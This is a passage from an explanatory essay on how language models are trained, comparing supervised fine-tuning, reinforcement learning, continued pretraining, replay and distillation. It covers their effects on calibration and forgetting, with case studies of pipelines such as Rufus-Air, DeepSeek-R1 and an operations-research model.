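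OpenAI reported such a change in GPT-4's 2023 technical report. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the base model's expected calibration error was 0.007, meaning that its confidence was typically off by less than one percentage point. After post-training, the error was 0.074, about ten times as large. Post-training barely changed GPT-4's average exam score, so the model had about the same knowledge, but its confidence was a less reliable guide to whether its answers were correct. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of SFT.

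Some of this damage is easy to undo. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that their RLHF model looked overconfident, but that raising its temperature largely corrected this. Raising the temperature works if training has exaggerated every preference by a similar factor. It would not have worked on text-davinci-002, where some answers had become nearly certain and all the sensible alternatives very rare.

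Another way to judge confidence is to ask the same question several times and see if the answers agree. This fails when a model gives much the same answer every time, whether or not it is right. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites an analysis by Liu of aligned models on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. For between 40% and 79% of the questions, a model's answers all had the same meaning. Karouzos and colleagues found that majority voting on this test made every model less accurate, because a model's answers often agreed on the misconception. On grade-school maths, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, because Think's 16 answers to a question were almost always the same.

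Reinforcement learning can also improve calibration if the reward depends on it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence $q$ along with its answer. With $c = 1$ for a correct answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward was

$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is highest when $q = p$. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different articles, a model trained only for correctness had a calibration error of 0.37. Adding the second term reduced this to 0.03, with almost no loss of accuracy. Overconfidence therefore results from what developers usually reward, and raters who prefer confident answers make it worse.

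### Why outside text causes more forgetting

A model can also lose abilities unrelated to its new training. Because all its abilities share the same weights, a larger change in behaviour on the new task usually does more damage to its other abilities. Reinforcement learning tends to produce a smaller change.

Suppose a model solves a problem in a fraction $a$ of its attempts. Many different policies would solve it every time. One of them, $\pi^*$, keeps the model's correct answers in their old proportions and drops the rest. For any other policy $\pi$ that only gives correct answers,

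$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \log\frac{1}{a} + \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The last term is never negative, so $\pi^*$ is the closest perfect policy to the starting model. Ideal reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward approaches this policy. If the model already succeeds 10% of the time, the distance is 2.3. If SFT instead teaches it to give one particular solution that it would have written once in a billion attempts, the model also solves the problem, but the distance is 20.7, nine times as large.

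Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested whether this distance predicts forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use, and also trained a robot-control model. SFT and reinforcement learning could both improve the new skill, but for the same improvement, SFT damaged unrelated abilities much more. The KL divergence between the old and new models, measured only on the new task, predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.71 in the language models. In a small image-recognition network, where the researchers could run many more variations, the $R^2$ was 0.96.

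The small network also showed that SFT doesn't have to forget more than reinforcement learning. It was trained to classify digits as even or odd, and any digit with the right parity counted as a correct label. When the researchers used SFT with the correct labels closest to the network's existing predictions, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. In another comparison, training only on the model's own successes preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO, while an offline method that also used bad answers forgot about as much as SFT. GRPO's advantage over SFT therefore came from training on the model's own answers and did not depend on penalizing mistakes.

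*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. The models forgot less with reinforcement learning than with SFT, and learned the new task at least as well. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, so it wasn't the reason. The models also forgot much less with ordinary SFT when they wrote a fresh set of answers before each pass through the data and trained on the correct ones.

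Rajani and colleagues (2025), in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, trained a model on the same maths problems with GRPO and with SFT. GRPO brought small gains in maths and a slight fall on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. SFT brought larger gains and a larger fall. It also changed the weights more, especially in middle layers that may store facts, but freezing parts of the network gave mixed results. In their title, they describe GRPO as something that "amplifies" existing capabilities and SFT as something that "replaces" them. Since SFT also taught the model more maths, some of the extra forgetting may result from learning more.

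### When on-policy training still forgets

Training a model on its own answers doesn't protect its abilities if the reward is bad. Clay and colleagues trained Olmo 3 with random rewards on 100 maths prompts, and its accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 86% to about 32%, while its MMLU score fell only from about 65% to 62%. When they used random rewards on 10,000 varied prompts, the model lost its abilities in every area they tested. Real rewards aren't random, but InstructGPT also did worse on several public tests after PPO, until OpenAI mixed pretraining text back into the training.

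Training a model on a fixed set of its own answers can also weaken it. In *On-Policy Distillation*, Lu and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (2025) ran SFT on answers that the model had just written, without selecting the best, and its ability to follow instructions declined at every practical learning rate. Although the data match the model exactly and in theory should not change it, each batch is a small and slightly unrepresentative sample, so each update moves the model a little. The remaining answers then come from an earlier version of the model, and nothing corrects the shift.

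### Replaying old data

Continued pretraining can't rely on the model's own answers to limit forgetting, since its purpose is to add text the model would not have written. Developers therefore replay old data, so that training also penalizes changes that raise the loss on the old text. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) found that 5% old data was enough when they moved a model from one English dataset to another, and they used 25% for a move from English to German. Combined with a suitable learning-rate schedule, replay roughly matched the results of training a new model on all the data, with much less compute. NVIDIA was more cautious when it added Indian languages to Nemotron, and took nine tenths of the tokens from the earlier mixture.

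Lu and colleagues measured the drawbacks of replay. They trained Qwen3-8B on their company's internal documents, then tested its knowledge of the documents and its ability to follow instructions. The scores are percentages.

| Training | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 85 |
| Documents only | 43 | 45 |
| 70% documents, 30% chat answers | 36 | 79 |
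| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41 | 83 |

Training on documents alone taught the model the most about them but nearly halved its instruction-following score. Mixing in chat answers prevented most of that drop, but the model learned less from the documents. A final step, on-policy distillation, recovered most of both the instruction following and the document knowledge. In this method, the student model generates an answer and a teacher model provides a probability for each token, which shows where the student should change. Here the teacher was the original Qwen3-8B, which had not been trained on the documents but still followed instructions well.

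This method uses neither human preferences nor a check for correct answers, so protection from forgetting isn't unique to reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to new skills in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. They used two copies of a model, a teacher with a worked example in its prompt and a student without it. The student learned from its own attempts, and it learned more and forgot less than with SFT on the same examples.

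All these methods reduce forgetting by keeping the model near what it would already write, which can also limit what it learns. Jiang and colleagues describe a version of SFT called DFT, which multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model already gives that token. This cancels the very large implied reward SFT gives to unlikely text and improves generalisation. But if a token in an unfamiliar surname has a probability of one in a thousand, the model gets only a thousandth of the usual push towards learning it.

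## What happens when the routes are chained in one pipeline?

When developers chain the routes, each stage changes what the next one can do. Continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) give a model new answers and habits, and reinforcement learning makes the successful ones more common. Developers can then use the resulting answers as SFT data for another model, which learns from outside text what the first model learned through selection among its own answers.

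Most companies publish scores only for the finished model, so readers can't tell what each stage contributed. A few open projects also publish scores for the checkpoints between stages.

### Eight stages in Rufus-Air

To make Rufus-Air, Amazon took the public base version of GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, and trained it with SFT and then seven stages of reinforcement learning. Chang and colleagues compared the SFT checkpoint with the official finished GLM-4.5-Air, whose developers had also used reinforcement learning. After SFT alone, Amazon's model scored 57.8% on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, while the official model scored 33.6%. Amazon's model also scored higher on another instruction test and on two years of the AIME maths competition. It scored lower only on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with 68.2% against 73.9%.

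This comparison shows that good SFT data can produce a strong model, but it doesn't measure how much SFT added to the base model. The later stages are easier to assess because each has a score from just before and just after. The table shows scores on one target test for each stage, in percent.

| Stage | What earned a reward | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | A correct final answer | GPQA | 68.2 | 73.5 |
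| Coding | A program that passes its tests | LiveCodeBench | 68.6 | 75.9 |
| Instruction following | Meeting every requirement | Multi-challenge | 31.1 | 55.8 |
| General tool use | The right final state in a simulated system | Tau2-Retail | 74.0 | 83.8 |
| Coding agent | Passing the task's tests | SWE-bench Verified | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Search agent | A judge model's score for the answer | BrowseComp | 34.2 | 37.2 |
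| RLHF | A reward model's score | Arena-Hard, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 |

For the coding stage, Chang and colleagues report that pass@1 rose by 7.3 points but pass@8 rose by only 2.3, so most of the improvement came on problems the model could already solve within eight attempts. The coding agent stage stopped when its computing budget ran out, so its small gains are weak evidence of what longer training would achieve.

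To give each stage better and worse answers to select between, the team removed prompts that the model nearly always solved and, in most stages, those it never solved. For the search agent, the model tried each question eight times. It failed every time on 15.5% of the questions and succeeded every time on 31.4%, and neither group could have produced a useful update. The team kept only the questions that the model had solved one to three times, about 2,200 of 36,614. In the reasoning stage, the team repeated the filtering during training, so problems that had been too hard entered the training set as the model improved.

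An earlier stage of reinforcement learning can also prepare a model for a later one. Instruction-following training helped more when it started from the reasoning checkpoint than from the SFT checkpoint. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model has to reason about a complicated set of requirements before it can meet them all.

But later training can undo an earlier gain. The SWE-bench score was back at 65.6% by the end of the pipeline. GPQA fell from 73.5% after the reasoning stage to 67.9% after the coding stage, then finished at 75.6%. Some of this is noise, since the checkpoint after instruction-following training scored 71.1% in one measurement and 73.4% in another.

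RLHF came last and was used only to address two problems left by the earlier stages. Answers had grown longer without becoming more useful, and no earlier reward had covered whether the final answer was harmful or incoherent. RLHF raised the creative writing score by 14 points, though the official GLM-4.5-Air still scored higher, at 60.3%.

### What continued pretraining added before SFT

Rufus-Air did not include continued pretraining. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute tested what continued pretraining adds before SFT, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash and operations research problems. For each problem, the model reads a description of a business problem, turns it into variables, constraints and a quantity to maximise or minimise, and writes a program that solves it.

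The team first examined 1,456 failures of the original model. When the model had one attempt and no examples, the most common mistakes concerned the form of the answer, such as adding formatting marks where only code was allowed. Five worked examples in the prompt cut these mistakes from 199 to 59, so the model already knew most of the conventions.

Other mistakes were harder to remove. In a staffing problem, the model allowed fractions of a worker and reported a cost of 28,125 instead of 28,250. It made the same mistake when given worked examples and when given 16 attempts. Often the program ran but had the wrong set of variables or constraints. The team concluded that the model needed SFT to learn the required form of an answer, and continued pretraining to learn how to set up the problems.

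To test this, the team ran the same SFT on the original model and on a version that had gone through continued pretraining. The pretraining text combined textbooks, papers and existing datasets with synthetic documents whose solutions had been verified by a solver program. Results from two of the four tests appear below, in percent. Feasible measures whether the program works, and ORGEval measures whether the model set up the problem in the same way as a reference solution.

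| Test | Attempts | Original | SFT only | Continued pretraining, then SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 1 | 60.5 | 65.9 | 71.2 |
| Feasible | 4 | 66.9 | 68.7 | 82.4 |
| ORGEval | 1 | 34.3 | 48.7 | 59.4 |
| ORGEval | 4 | 49.5 | 56.4 | 67.3 |

SFT alone improved the Feasible score by 5.5 points with one attempt but by only 1.8 with four. This looks like selection, which makes sense because the team made the SFT examples by cleaning and repairing the model's own answers. Continued pretraining followed by SFT improved the score with four attempts by 15.5 points, so the model could now solve many problems it had rarely solved before.

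However, the original model scored 71.6% on ORGEval when its prompt contained five worked examples. The fully trained model scored lower than this without examples, so the original model could already set up many of these problems when shown how. With examples, the fully trained model reached 84.5%, which suggests that training also added something the prompt did not supply.

The benefit of continued pretraining almost disappeared in a larger model. With four attempts and averaged over all four tests, it raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 72.2% after SFT alone to 78.9%, but raised the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro only from 76.7% to 77.3%. It is doubtful that Pro gained less because it had learned more of the subject in its original pretraining, since it scored no higher than Flash before any of this training. The team tuned the method on Flash, which could account for some of the difference.

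### Preparing a model for reinforcement learning

An earlier training stage can prepare a model for reinforcement learning even if it barely improves the model's scores. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts. A group of 16 answers contains a success only 1.6% of the time, and the other groups produce no update. If SFT or midtraining raises the success rate to 5%, about 56% of groups contain both successes and failures, so reinforcement learning gets a useful signal 35 times as often, even though the model still fails 95% of the time.

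In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models of the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. In this puzzle, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as $(30 - 25 + 3) \times 4$. Both models started with low scores. After 250 steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

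Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failing approaches much more often than Llama did. To test whether these behaviors mattered, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet used them. After the same reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned Llama did as well as Qwen or better.

The SFT examples worked equally well when all their final answers were wrong. SFT therefore had to make Llama try things and check them, but it didn't have to teach Llama how to solve the puzzles. Llama could then learn from the rewards which attempts worked. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder text did not help, so the benefit didn't come from longer answers alone.

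Some of the examples also demonstrated setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. When Llama began reinforcement learning with all four habits, the training made checking and backtracking more common and the other two less common.

The habits can also come from continued pretraining on text about other problems. Gandhi and colleagues searched a collection of mathematical web pages for documents that showed them, and had a larger Qwen model rewrite these as questions with reasoning and answers. Training Llama on 8.3 million tokens of this text was enough for it to match Qwen after reinforcement learning. An equal amount of rewritten mathematics without the habits brought little improvement. This control is convincing because the same model rewrote both sets in the same format.

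These experiments used one puzzle and two small models, so other tasks may depend on other habits. Llama's original pretraining data also probably included many examples of people checking their work, so the extra training may have taught it to use a familiar habit in a new setting.

### Splitting the budget between midtraining and reinforcement learning

If midtraining prepares a model for reinforcement learning, a developer with a fixed budget has to decide how to divide it between the two. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) studied this choice in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained models of only 100 million parameters from scratch on synthetic word problems, so they could control everything the models saw. They measured a problem's difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations it required, and counted an answer as correct only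 if every step was right.

Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. On these, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128. On harder problems it also improved pass@128, as long as the reinforcement learning problems had 11 to 14 operations, slightly beyond what the model had learned in pretraining. This agrees with Qu's distinction between amplifying solutions a model already finds and teaching it to combine steps it knows.

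A little exposure in pretraining could make a large difference. In another experiment, the models learned long problems in one setting, such as a zoo, and saw only two-operation problems in another, such as a school. When the second setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, reinforcement learning could not teach the models to solve long problems there. At 1%, it could, even for problems with 20 operations.

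For the budget experiment, Zhang and colleagues converted the cost of reinforcement learning into an equivalent number of midtraining tokens:

$$T_{\text{RL}} \approx \tfrac{5}{3}\, N\, r\, L,$$

where $N$ is the number of problems, $r$ the number of attempts at each and $L$ the length of an attempt. With six attempts of 2,048 tokens, practising one problem costs as much as midtraining on 20,480 tokens. Both stages used problems with 11 to 14 operations, but in midtraining the model read correct solutions, while in reinforcement learning it had to find them.

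The best split of the budget between midtraining and reinforcement learning depended on the goal. For new problems with 11 to 14 operations, it was best to put all or most of the budget into midtraining, and pass@1 was highest when 20% went to reinforcement learning. For problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither stage had covered, it was better to put most of the budget into reinforcement learning. Some midtraining still helped on these problems, and the combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%.

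Results from models this small don't show what percentage a commercial developer should use, but they help explain why midtraining became common. Reading solutions is an efficient way for a model to learn steps it would rarely find by itself, and practice then extends those steps to longer problems. Zhang and colleagues also cite work by Wang and colleagues in which midtraining on structured reasoning made Llama models respond to reinforcement learning about as well as stronger Qwen models.

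### Why the best SFT score can be a poor start

Developers often save several checkpoints during SFT and continue from the one with the best scores. But *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang et al., 2025), cited by Qu, found that checkpoints with higher accuracy after SFT could end up worse after identical reinforcement learning. Pass@k at large $k$ and loss on held-out examples predicted the final result much better than SFT accuracy did.

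A checkpoint with a higher pass@1 can be a worse starting point for reinforcement learning. Suppose one checkpoint always solves 60% of the training problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem 45% of the time. The first has the higher pass@1, but its pass@16 is also 60%, while the second's is almost 100%. With 16 attempts per problem, the first checkpoint's attempts at any given problem all succeed or all fail, so reinforcement learning can't improve it. The second gets a mix of successes and failures on nearly every problem, and could eventually solve them all.

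SFT can produce the first kind of checkpoint if it makes the model give much the same answer every time. The designers of Avalon-M1 limited their SFT data to avoid this. The Rufus-Air team also stopped early, continuing from a checkpoint about halfway through the SFT run. Training loss kept falling for three passes through the data, but scores on separate tests levelled off during the first. The team did not publish a comparison of how different checkpoints responded to reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether this was the best choice.

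### DeepSeek-R1 and reinforcement learning without SFT

In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that it had trained R1-Zero without SFT, applying only reinforcement learning to the base model DeepSeek-V3. It rewarded correct answers and use of a required format. According to the *DeepSeek-R1* report, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The base model was good enough to find correct solutions without worked examples from SFT.

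R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages because its rewards depended only on the answer and the format. For R1, DeepSeek first ran SFT on a few thousand readable examples, then ran reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. It then repeated both stages, with a larger round of SFT. The first SFT stage mainly gave reinforcement learning a more readable style to start from. R1 reached 79.8% on the AIME, but the later stages make it hard to say how much that first stage contributed to accuracy.

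DeepSeek also compared two ways to improve a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B. More than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning brought it to 47.0% on the AIME. SFT on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared with R1 brought the same base model to 72.6%. The smaller model improved far more from training on R1's solutions than from reinforcement learning on its own attempts.

The comparison leaves out the compute DeepSeek used to train R1, so it doesn't show that distillation takes less compute overall. It also leaves out distillation followed by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek wrote that this improved the distilled models further, but did not include the results.

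Later experiments by Gandhi and colleagues suggest that whether reinforcement learning succeeds without SFT depends on habits the base model already has. The advantage of distillation fits the pass@k results of Yue and colleagues, whose distilled model beat its base model at every $k$. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) cites a report by the Qwen team that on-policy distillation, which trains the small model on its own answers, reached a leading maths score with roughly a tenth of the compute that reinforcement learning needed.

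R1-Zero's language problem has returned even in newer pipelines that include SFT. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) describe Gnani.AI's model for English and eight Indian languages. They used continued pretraining to strengthen the Indian languages, then SFT, then reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks. The last stage improved maths, science and instruction following. But when questions in Indian languages had to be answered from a given passage, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%.

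The model could probably still use the languages. When it did answer in the right script, its accuracy was about twice as high as before, although these may have been mainly easier questions. The rewards had never required the answer to be in the language of the question. In a separate branch, Raj and colleagues added a reward for this, and the model went back to answering in the right language. Compared with the starting model, that branch gained 14.6 points on a set of Indian-language tests and lost 5.4 in English, while the released model gained 5.2 and lost 1.7. A later stage can undo a behavior learned in SFT if the reward doesn't depend on that behavior.

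### From one model's selection to another's training text

R1 also shows how selection in one model becomes injection in another. Suppose a large model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60%. For the large model, this is selection. A small model might write a correct solution only once in a million attempts, so its own reinforcement learning would almost never find one. SFT on the large model's solutions is injection for the small model, and might raise its success rate to 2%. A group of 16 attempts then includes a success about 28% of the time, often enough for reinforcement learning to raise the rate further.

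To make this work, the small model's developer needs only text from a model that has already found the solutions, not a better reward or more practice problems. The text also carries that model's other habits, as with ChatGPT's goblins and the traits that Gemini models passed to one another.

The loop is less useful when a model generates its own training data. *SLAI T-Rex* tried SFT on 3,000, 10,000 and 50,000 examples produced from the model's own answers. On OptiBench, a set of optimisation problems, the original model scored 63.3%, compared with 62.7% after training on 10,000 examples and 58.7% after 50,000. The paper attributes the decline to repeated rounds, which let through more bad examples and amplified the model's errors. Cleaning and repairing the 10,000 examples raised the score to 64.2%. Without a more knowledgeable teacher, any improvement has to come from checking and repairing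 the data.

Rufus-Air depends on other models at nearly every stage. Some of its SFT answers came from models such as DeepSeek-R1, so part of what it learned in SFT came from other companies' reinforcement learning. Its RLHF reward model is a version of Qwen3-8B. Before Rufus-Air practised on maths and coding problems, the team removed those that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B could not solve, since they might have had faulty answers or tests. This improved the data, but it also excluded valid problems that were too hard for GPT-OSS-120B.
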